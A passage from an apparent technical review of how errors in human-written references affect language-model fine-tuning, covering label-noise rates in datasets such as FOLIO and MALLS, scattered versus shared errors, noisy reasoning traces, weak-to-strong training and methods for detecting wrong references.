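| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

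EAFT reduced the general loss by between a third and four-fifths and kept most of the target gain, except in tool use, where the gain was small. The first row depends heavily on the Chinese test, which fell by 10.7 points under SFT, while MMLU fell by 0.6. The researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are. Models again wrote the mathematics and medical references, so the experiments don't measure how many confident conflicts human writing contains.

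Wu, Tam and colleagues tried a cruder filter on human MBPP solutions, removing every token with a probability below 0.4 from the training loss, whatever its entropy. For Gemma, this removed 24% of the tokens and eliminated the 38% drop in performance on other tasks. But removing a random quarter of the tokens also reduced the drop, to 8.6%. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which tokens were removed, and the damage in the original run may have been unusually sensitive to small changes in training.

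### When the reference should win

In a confident conflict, the model's prediction differs from the writer's text, and sometimes the writer is right. If an official has left office since pretraining, the model may still assign the old name a probability close to 1. A reference with the new name is then a confident conflict, even though the training is meant to teach that name. With a weight of 0.06, roughly 18 times as many updates of the same size would be needed for the same effect. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise against using EAFT to correct outdated facts. They add that it preserves a model's errors whenever the model is confidently wrong.

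The problem could be common in human references, because writers often add specific facts. Wang and colleagues observe that low-entropy tokens are often nouns and numbers, where a model needs to be stable. Diao and colleagues found that confident conflicts are mostly specific names, rare technical terms and noise. Reducing the loss on these tokens makes the model learn less from a writer's typos, but also less from a specialist's corrections.

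Removing such tokens completely also hurts performance. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's mathematics score fell from 68.3% before training to 65.6%. They take this as a sign that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. The evidence is indirect, because the filter also removed tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly.

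## Errors in references and their effect on training

When a reference contradicts a confident model, the writer may have made a mistake. The damage from such mistakes depends on how many references are wrong and whether they are wrong in the same way.

### Kinds of error and how common they are

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A solution to the cookie problem ends with 5 cookies each instead of 6 |
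| Unsupported claim | An abstract announces a benefit that the article's results do not establish |
| Omission | A translation leaves out part of the original sentence |
| Mismatch with the prompt | "Swimming at night is dangerous" comes with a French sentence about the strawberry season |
| Disagreement | A sentence has two valid readings, and the reference gives only one |

Researchers call wrong, incomplete and mismatched references "label noise". Disagreement between valid answers is a separate problem. The reference is correct, but training on it lowers the probability of the other valid answers.

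Error rates vary widely between datasets. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K problems contain breaking errors. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found errors in more than 40% of the items they checked in two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language that a computer can reason with. Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. In FOLIO, 117 formulas (42.5%) were wrong. Of these, 29 broke the rules of the notation, for example with mismatched parentheses, and 88 were well formed but misstated the sentence. In MALLS, 42 formulas were wrong.

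GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, so their error rate is not a human error rate, although the dataset's makers said humans had checked these items. The reviewers do not seem to have been too strict, since they found no errors in a control set of 213 student answers that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool. The checked items come from validation and test sets, but FOLIO's makers split the data at random, so its training set probably has a similar error rate.

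The reviewers recorded ambiguity separately. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one, and the two readings need different formulas. About 18% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items were ambiguous in this sense. In 7% to 9% of cases, the reviewers initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct, so any measured error rate depends partly on who is checking.

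Wrong references also distort test results. When Brunello and colleagues scored Gemma 4 31B against their corrected FOLIO formulas, its accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. Part of the rise may come from the cleaner list of symbols the model received along with the corrections. The researchers did not measure the effect on training.

Unsupported claims and omissions are harder to count. Datasets of scientific summaries usually use the author's abstract as the reference, but earlier studies of medical papers found abstracts with missing results, inconsistent numbers and conclusions stronger than the evidence. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) used four automatic metrics to score 10,000 biomedical abstracts against their articles. On AlignScore, which estimates how well the article supports the summary, the median was 0.63, and a tenth of the abstracts scored below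 0.47. These scores show that quality varies widely, but they are not error rates because no cut-off separates faulty abstracts from sound ones.

The four metrics also agreed poorly with each other. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.52, and both of those metrics used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. SummaC was almost uncorrelated with the other three.

The scores were still useful for choosing training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the 5,000 abstracts with the highest AlignScore out of 100,000, and compared it with a model trained on all 100,000. The smaller set gave better results on three of the four metrics. The gain on AlignScore is partly circular, because the researchers used that metric to choose the data. The gain on FineSurE, a separate check for factual errors, is better evidence (0.957 against 0.935). The full set gave better results on G-Eval, which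 also measures coherence and relevance.

### Model outputs rated above the references

Researchers working on summarisation found early reasons to doubt human-written references. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues cite a 2020 study that removed headlines that their articles did not support, a 2021 study that filtered references to stop models inventing names, and a 2022 study that revised unfaithful references instead of discarding them.

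Their figures allow a rough comparison between human-written abstracts and model summaries. The abstracts averaged 0.62 on AlignScore. Qwen2.5-3B's summaries of other articles from the same collection averaged 0.74 without fine-tuning and 0.83 after training on the 100,000 abstracts. On G-Eval, the abstracts scored higher than the model, averaging 0.90 against 0.82 without fine-tuning and 0.87 after it. A summary that stays close to the article's wording will probably score well on a measure of support even if a reader would prefer the author's abstract.

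The best-known case in translation comes from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), which compared human references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA-13B, a smaller model built for translation. The references came from FLORES-200, a respected set of human translations, with 2,009 sentences per direction. The languages were German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, each paired with English. Two large scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated the human and machine translations using only the source sentence.

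| Translation | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 85.3 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 94.4 |
| ALMA-13B | 88.3 | 92.7 | 85.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 94.2 |

For translations into English, KIWI-XXL scored GPT-4's version above the reference for 79% of sentences, and XCOMET for 54%. For translations from English, the references had higher average scores, but the models' versions scored higher on 35% to 49% of sentences.

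The difference between the two directions probably comes from how FLORES-200 was made. Translators put English sentences into the other languages, so in the tests into English, the "reference" is the original sentence and the "source" is a translation of it.

Xu and colleagues' main example of a flawed reference is the English sentence "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." They call it flawed because it leaves out the full name of the CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, which the models' translations spell out. But the mistake is probably in the Chinese version, which says that Michel Martelly had been selected for the council five times. Martelly was Haiti's president, and the English sentence means that this was the fifth council under him. Both models translated the Chinese faithfully.

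The pair would still be poor training data, because its two halves differ in meaning. But it is weak evidence that people translate worse than models. The tests from English are the fairer comparison. In those tests, the human translations were slightly better on average, though far from uniformly so.

### Corrupting references on purpose

Real datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of errors, so researchers also add errors to clean datasets. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) did this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were labelling reviews as positive or negative, answering questions from a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the targets by flipping a review's label, giving a question the answer to another question, or replacing a translation with an unrelated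 French sentence. The test data stayed clean.

| Task and score | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, F1 | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, F1 | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
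| Questions, F1 | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, BLEU | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation, BLEU | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation, BLEU | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between two translations. When 40% of the training targets were wrong, Qwen2's sentiment accuracy fell by almost 37 points, to little better than guessing, but its BLEU score fell by only 2 points. GPT-2's BLEU score fell by nearly two-thirds, but it could barely translate to begin with.

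Some results improve as errors increase. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions when 30% of the training answers were wrong and 73.9 when 40% were wrong. The extra errors are unlikely to have helped, and chance in training is a better explanation. When the researchers repeated the 40% sentiment run with three other random seeds, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Any single figure in the table is therefore weak evidence, although the general decline across models and tasks is clear.

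It also mattered which references the researchers corrupted. According to an appendix, GPT-2's sentiment accuracy fell to 75.5% when they flipped the 40% of labels with the most influence on the model, but only to 82.3% when they picked the labels at random. The main table has the lower figure, so it may exaggerate the harm from ordinary mistakes.

Typing errors and bad grammar in the prompts made little difference in most runs. SFT usually leaves the prompt out of the loss. A model trained this way learns to cope with misspelt questions, but it would learn to produce the misspellings if they were in the references. Earlier translation work that the paper cites also found that corrupted targets did much more damage than corrupted source sentences.

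### Scattered errors and shared errors

A flipped sentiment label always has the same wrong value, while 8,000 unrelated French sentences are wrong in nearly 8,000 different ways. This probably explains much of the contrast in Qwen2's scores.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the references for some kind of prompt is correct, and that the errors are spread evenly over $k$ wrong answers. A model that fits these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of $c$ and each wrong answer $(1-c)/k$. Greedy decoding is therefore right whenever

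$$c > \frac{1-c}{k}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If all the incorrect references give the same wrong answer, more than half of the references must be correct for the correct answer to be the most common. If the errors are spread evenly over 19 wrong answers, just over 5% is enough. When 60% of the references are correct, the most common wrong answer has a 40% share in the first case and about 2% in the second. Spreading the errors doesn't help a model that samples its answers in proportion to these shares, because it is wrong 40% of the time in both cases.

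The updates to the model behave similarly. Suppose 400 of 1,000 references are wrong, and each reference pushes the model's parameters by one unit. If the 400 errors push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined push is about $\sqrt{400} = 20$ units. If they all push the same way, their combined push is 400 units, compared with 600 from the correct references. Real gradients differ in size and are never wholly unrelated, so this example only illustrates the contrast.

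The question-answering results fit this account less well. The wrong answers there were scattered too, yet Qwen2 lost 18 points, possibly because an answer borrowed from another question rarely appears in the passage. The wrong answers would then have this in common even though their words differ, and the model could learn not to rely on the passage.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested scattered and consistent errors in a more controlled experiment. Small models were trained from scratch on datasets that contained each mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one dataset the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

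Krestnikov then added up the probability of the correct solution and of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of this total. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. With the false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length, so the model showed almost no preference. Models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, though smaller models did not always favour the correct solution.

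With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while the one trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. This gap is larger than the difference in probability because spreading errors over different wrong answers also makes the correct answer more likely to rank first.

Models can prefer a shared error to the correct solution if the error is common enough. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, the figure rose to 90%. Not every consistent error has as strong an effect. With another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the models preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of comparisons.

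These models learned only from the contradictory data. A pretrained model has already learned some arithmetic, so it might resist a false rule for longer, but it might be less resistant where its pretraining data contains the same misconception.

Annotators often make the same mistakes, for example because they misread the same instruction or hold the same false belief. One person's habit can also affect a large share of the data. Five people wrote half of the WebGPT dataset, so a habit of one of them could affect a tenth of it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite artificial random errors but much less well with realistic errors that depended on the content of the example. Experiments with random corruption therefore probably understate the harm from human errors.

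### Clean patterns first, errors later

A model usually learns the pattern that most references share before it memorises the exceptions. This happens because the gradient on a reference token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, so it shrinks as $p$ rises. Suppose 90 of 100 references are correct, and consider one decisive token in each.

| | Early in training | After the pattern is learned |
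|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct reference's token | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a wrong reference's token | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total push from 90 correct references | 72 | 4.5 |
| Total push from 10 wrong references | 8 | 9.8 |
| Share of the push from wrong references | 10% | 69% |

Early in training, most of the gradient comes from the correct references, which push the model in similar directions. Once the model predicts these well, they contribute little, and most of the gradient comes from the wrong references. Further training then mostly teaches the model to reproduce the errors in individual references.

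Sheng Liu and co-workers described this early-learning pattern in 2020 and used it to justify stopping training early. In 2022, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei divided BERT's fine-tuning on noisy data into fitting, stable and memorisation phases. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* summarises both papers and cites a 2024 finding that LoRA and similar methods resist label noise better than full fine-tuning, perhaps because they add too few parameters to memorise as much. In its own test at 40% noise, GPT-2 reached 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA, which does not support that finding.

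Gekhman and colleagues found that models also learned facts that were new to them late in training. Early stopping therefore limits the damage from errors, but it also prevents the model from learning correct new facts. It gives little protection against a mistake repeated across much of the dataset, because the model can learn a widespread false rule as early as a true one.

### Errors in reasoning steps

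A worked solution can contain a wrong step and still be mostly right. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguished errors that stay local from errors that spread. For example, one line of a written-out addition might give the carry as 7 instead of 1. The error stays local if the next column still adds 1, but if that column adds 7, everything after it is wrong.

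Pythia-410m was fine-tuned on 20,000 worked calculations at a time. With local errors in every training example, the model still learned addition perfectly when 70% of the digits were random, but it failed once the share of random digits passed about 75%.

The earlier calculation explains part of this tolerance. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, then at 70% corruption the correct digit appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8%. The correct digit remains the most common until corruption reaches 90%. The model failed sooner, probably because it also needs earlier steps to work out the next one, and too few of those were still correct. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model normally draws on several earlier steps, so a single error does not mislead it.

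Errors that spread were much more harmful than local ones. Corrupting more than half of the new values as they arose in the calculation destroyed performance on every task. For finding the median of a list, the model stopped learning reliably when more than 30% were corrupted. The percentages for local and spreading errors are not directly comparable, because one is a share of digits and the other a share of entire numbers, but the difference in outcome is large.

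When the researchers deleted 75% of the lines at random from every addition, accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 91% when they deleted all the intermediate lines. Irregular gaps seem to have reduced accuracy more than leaving out the working entirely, at least on a task simple enough to learn from answers alone.

When Havrilla and Iyer trained the model on answers to addition problems without the working, its accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%. An error in a terse human reference may therefore do more harm than one in a long reference, because the terse reference contains nothing else from which the model could learn the method.

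Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found a similar tolerance in natural mathematical text. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and divided them by final answer into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces. They then trained separate models on each set. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics tests, using the standard loss:

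| Model trained | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these models and two versions of the loss, training on incorrect traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on correct ones. The models also did not simply memorise the wrong answers. After training on incorrect traces, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 34.6% of the problems it had seen solved wrongly, up from about 13% before.

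Yu and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn ways of working from long traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through. One of their example problems is to multiply a long chain of fractions in which almost everything cancels. The correct trace gets 502. The incorrect one starts a term too late and gets 503/2, but it uses the same cancellation and explains it just as clearly.

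That example also shows the limits of the result. A competent model wrote these traces, and the researchers acknowledge that many are nearly correct. The incorrect set also contains more solutions to hard problems, on which Qwen3-4B fails more often, and harder problems may teach more. When Chandra and colleagues trained a model on solutions that were wrong throughout, it did much worse than when they trained it on correct ones. In a smaller test, *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) disturbed 5% to 20% of the reasoning steps in its training data and found no clear loss of accuracy in Qwen3-4B. These results suggest keeping a human solution that has a sound method and an arithmetic slip if nobody can correct it, but they don't support keeping one with the wrong method.

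### Annotators weaker than the model

A model trained with SFT can do better than its references if it decodes greedily and their errors are scattered. It also has knowledge from pretraining that the annotators may lack. Xu and colleagues argue that SFT limits a model to the quality of its references, which would be true of a model that reproduced the references' distribution exactly and sampled from it.

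In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced this as a research problem called weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model trains on a weak supervisor's labels. According to *DC-W2S* (2026), which applies the idea to reasoning in biology, the main finding is that strong students outperform their weak supervisors because they have better internal representations. The labels can point the model to a task it can already partly do, even when some of them are wrong.

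The outcome again depends on whether the errors are shared. Suppose three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If annotators are each right 70% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 70% of the time, however many annotators there are. A strong model trained on their labels faces the same problem, and it may detect the pattern in their mistakes better than they can. For example, if reviewers consistently approve long, confident proofs without following the argument, a proof's length and confident tone predict their labels better than its correctness does.

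Later work tries to judge the labels before training on them. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates when to trust the weak teacher and leaves the training procedure unchanged, so it needs neither several teachers nor repeated rounds of training.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removes the annotators altogether. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that fit together. The version for large datasets works as follows:

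1. The pretrained model labels every example.
2. The algorithm resolves contradictions, such as two conflicting answers that the model has both marked as correct.
3. It splits the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the part left out.
4. It resolves contradictions again, merges the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

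The procedure favours labels that the model can predict from the other labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and related methods have matched fine-tuning on true labels. The result matters to anyone paying for human references, but it shows only that the models already had the ability needed for the tasks tested.

Labels can also be coherent but false, as Krestnikov's false rules show. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test such methods under more realistic conditions, and no technique did reliably well on them. The accompanying paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes three difficulties. A feature other than truth may stand out more in the data, such as a text's political leaning or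 what most people believe, and labels that follow it can be perfectly coherent. The training examples may be almost all correct, which gives the model little chance to learn what an incorrect one looks like. Some tasks may be beyond the model, and it may still label them with high confidence. Combining several unsupervised predictors sometimes helped, as did mixing unsupervised methods with training on easier examples that people can label, but neither helped dependably. Human references therefore remain useful even where the model is better than its annotators on average, provided that the annotators can get at least the easier cases right.

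## Finding wrong references and telling them from unfamiliar ones

A reference can have a high loss because it is wrong, because it states a fact the model hasn't learned, or because it uses wording the model would rarely use. A developer who looks for errors by starting with the highest-loss references may therefore find correct ones too. *ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) treats all three cases alike, defining unreliable training data as samples with consistently high or unstable losses. Its method flags a reply whose loss is more than one standard deviation above the running average for replies at the same depth in a conversation. If losses followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag about 16% of the replies in a dataset with no errors.

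ReSURE gives less weight to high-loss replies during fine-tuning. One ReSURE experiment added GSM8K to the conversations to simulate noise, although GSM8K contains few errors. Ordinary fine-tuning on volunteer-written conversations from OpenAssistant lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 7.13 to 6.20, while ReSURE raised it to 7.26. But the gain may come from avoiding text unlike the model's own output, so it isn't evidence that the method finds errors.

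### Detectors built for classification

Researchers designed the classic detectors for classifiers, where each example has one label from a short list. Small-loss selection relies on the tendency of models to learn common patterns before exceptions:

1. Train on the whole dataset for a short time.
2. Compute the loss of each example.
3. Estimate the share of wrong labels, and set aside that share of the examples, starting with the highest losses.
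4. Continue training on the rest, and repeat the selection as the model improves.

In open-ended text, wording can affect the loss more than correctness does. Keeping only the references with the smallest loss can therefore discard a correct but oddly worded answer and keep a wrong one written in the model's usual style. Averaging the loss over a long reference also reduces the effect of a single wrong token.

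Scoring tokens separately avoids this dilution. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, compare a base model $\theta$ with a better model $\theta'$ and score each token by

$$\log p_{\theta'}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train only on the highest-scoring tokens, keeping a fixed percentage because they know of no workable way to estimate how many tokens are bad. By "bad" they mostly mean uninformative. In one version, the better model is the base model fine-tuned on part of the same dataset. This fine-tuning makes a mistake that recurs throughout the dataset more probable, so the mistake would probably get a high score.

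Northcutt and co-workers introduced confident learning, which adjusts for a model's tendency to give some classes higher probabilities than others. Suppose ten film reviews are each labelled "positive" or "negative". The developer splits them into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so no model scores a review it was trained on. The threshold for a class is the average probability the models give that class across the reviews labelled with it.

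| Label | Probability of that label in five reviews | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Negative | 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.59 |

The method flags a review if the probability of the other class reaches that class's threshold. The "positive" review at 0.10 has a 0.90 probability of being negative, which is above the threshold of 0.59, so the method flags it. It also flags the "negative" review at 0.20. It doesn't flag the "negative" review at 0.40, because the probability of "positive" is 0.60, below the threshold of 0.71. That review counts towards neither class. Among the rest, one in five "positive" labels and one in four "negative" labels look wrong, so the estimated error rate is 22.5%.

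Confident learning needs classes to average over, which open-ended references lack because almost every one is a different text. A developer can still apply the method to a part with fixed options, such as the final letter of a multiple-choice answer. The method also assumes that the chance of confusing two classes depends only on the classes, but human errors often depend on the example's content.

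A third approach tracks the loss over training. The developer records the probability the model gives each label after every epoch, then computes its average and spread. Labels whose probability stays low are the most suspicious. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a paper on image benchmarks, cites work by Swayamdipta and co-workers that used such records to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. A related method by Pleiss and co-workers uses the margin between the label's score and the highest score among the other classes.

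SFT often lasts only a few epochs, so each example's training curve has few points. Models also learn unknown facts late, so a correct birthplace that the model doesn't already know could produce much the same curve as a wrong one. An error that many references share could also produce the same curve as a correct label.

### Comparing references with repeated samples

When a reference has a checkable answer, the developer can sample several answers from the starting model and count how many match the reference. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) sorts questions this way. If only some samples match, it infers that the model has the knowledge but reasons unreliably. If none match, it attributes the failure to the model's reasoning or knowledge.

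That last inference can be badly wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task pairs a bug report with hidden tests that determine whether a model's fix earns a reward. They used two AI models to look for tests that rejected correct fixes, and counted a suspected test only if it rejected a reasonable fix when run. In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. With human annotations from another project, the figures were 61% and 21%.

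If the model never solves a task, that is therefore a strong reason to check it, but checking only those tasks would miss many errors. Of the 512 tasks, 57 were faulty and never solved. Judging from the paper's counts, roughly 80 other faulty tasks were solved at least once, so the unsolved tasks include only about two-fifths of the faulty ones. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a fix is correct either, because at least 26% of the distinct fixes that passed on the audited tasks were wrong. These rates are for software tests and may be quite different for references in other fields.

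Free-form answers are harder to match against a reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines graders that label anything the reference doesn't support as a hallucination. Most of these graders' errors are rejections of correct answers that add true information. A developer who used such a grader would underestimate how much the model knows and send too many correct references for review.

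### Review by a second model

A reviewing model can judge a reference directly. Brunello and colleagues tested this on the logic datasets FOLIO and MALLS, where over 40% of the checked formulas were wrong. The model labelled each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement unless it labelled the formula correct. A human would then check the formulas labelled uncertain first, then those labelled incorrect, and finally those labelled correct. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the human had reviewed about 20% of the items, and MALLS after about 5%. If the human had reviewed the original formulas in random order, reaching the same accuracy would have taken 76% of the items in each dataset.

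The researchers simulated a human reviewer who never made a mistake, and much of the improvement came from the model's replacements. FOLIO started at 57.5% correct, so a reviewer who checked 20% of the items could have raised it to at most 77.5%, even if every checked item had an error to correct. The model's replacements must have contributed at least the remaining 12.5 points of the improvement in FOLIO, and at least 27 points in MALLS.

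Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. It approved about half of each dataset, and more than 97% of the approved formulas were right. The researchers also had the model discard the original formulas and write new ones before judging them, but this worked less well, so even references with an error rate above 40% contained information that the model could use.

*RobustFT* combines sampling, review and replacement. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, proceed as follows:

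1. The starting model answers each prompt directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and reflection.
2. A checker compares both answers with the reference and marks the reference as clean if all three are consistent.
3. For each suspect reference, the model answers once more with similar clean examples in its prompt.
4. A reviewing step merges this answer with the reasoned one to make a new reference.
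5. The developer keeps the half of the new references that the model was most confident about, adds the clean ones and fine-tunes on the result.

They tested this on datasets with deliberately added errors. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on three of these datasets. SelfSelect is a baseline in which the model selects its own training data.

| Training | MMLU, 30% wrong | MMLU, 70% wrong | ARC, 30% wrong | ARC, 70% wrong | PubMedQA, 30% wrong | PubMedQA, 70% wrong |
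|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 65.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Standard SFT | 59.5 | 37.3 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| SelfSelect | 59.1 | 44.0 | 76.8 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 22.6 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 67.6 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 75.0 |

Luo and colleagues conclude from SelfSelect's results that models can't effectively identify errors without help. The results are mixed, since SelfSelect beat standard SFT on ARC (science questions) at every error rate but lost to it on PubMedQA (medical questions) at two of the three. RobustFT's scores barely change as the share of wrong references rises from 30% to 70%, and they stay within 4 points of the untrained model's, which suggests that the method mostly protects abilities the model already has. These tasks provide little evidence about references from specialists who know much more than the model. The scores measure the whole procedure,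 so they don't show how many errors the checker caught.

More recent models can clean a dataset without being told what is wrong with it. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) corrupted about 40,000 examples in which a model has to call a software function. Seven leading models, which weren't told about the corruption, each built a training set of up to 16,000 of these examples for Qwen2-1.5B. The small model's average accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 82.0% across the seven sets, compared with 70.5% when it was trained on a random sample of the corrupted data and 81.7% when it was trained on clean data.

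The cleaning models could submit up to 20 training sets per run and see each one's test score, and the researchers report the best score. On a hidden test, which is a fairer measure, the cleaned sets scored 57.3% to 59.4%, compared with 55.2% for the corrupted sample and 60.2% for clean data, so cleaning recovered between two-fifths and four-fifths of the loss. Function calls also have a strict format that a program can partly check, which makes errors in them easier to find than errors in an essay.

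### Letting a model overrule its annotators

All these methods use a model's answers as evidence against human-written ones, which is risky when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a detector based on how much the sampled answers vary had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Self-consistent errors do not become rarer as models grow, and reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent.

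A rough calculation shows when overruling people pays off. Let $e$ be the share of references that are wrong, $a$ the share of questions on which the model is consistently right, and $b$ the share on which it is consistently wrong. Suppose the developer replaces every reference that the model consistently contradicts. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators', this corrects a share $ea$ of the dataset and spoils a share $(1-e)b$. It reduces the number of errors only if

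$$ea > (1-e)\,b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad e > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$, the break-even error rate is 12.5%. In a set of 1,000 references with 100 errors, the replacements would correct 70 references and spoil 90, raising the total to 120 errors. At FOLIO's error rate of 42.5%, the same model would reduce 425 errors to about 185. Brunello and colleagues saw milder damage when they ran their procedure on formulas that were already correct, where it introduced errors in up to 5% of cases.

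A consistent contradiction still helps in choosing which references a person should check. It is better evidence if it can be checked without relying on a model's judgement, for example by running the code or looking up the source. Zhang and colleagues required a demonstration by running code, and two of them then reviewed a sample without seeing the verdicts. In 33 of 45 flagged cases, both agreed that the test required something the task had not specified. A separate check of 79 tasks that the models had cleared found that 2 were faulty.

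### Annotator reliability and disagreement

If a dataset records who wrote each label, the developer can look for unreliable people as well as wrong labels. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each annotator $i$ an expertise value $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which the model learns during fine-tuning. With $K$ possible labels, the probability that the annotator chooses label $y$ is

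$$\beta_i\,p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

An annotator with $\beta_i = 1$ follows the model's distribution, and one with $\beta_i = 0$ guesses. Differentiating the loss shows that each label's usual SFT gradient gets the weight

$$\frac{\beta_i\,p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\beta_i\,p_\theta(y \mid x) + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

Suppose there are four options and the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.05. The weight is 0.64 if the annotator's expertise is 0.9, but only 0.02 if the expertise is 0.1. A trusted annotator can therefore still correct the model, which a filter based on loss alone would prevent.

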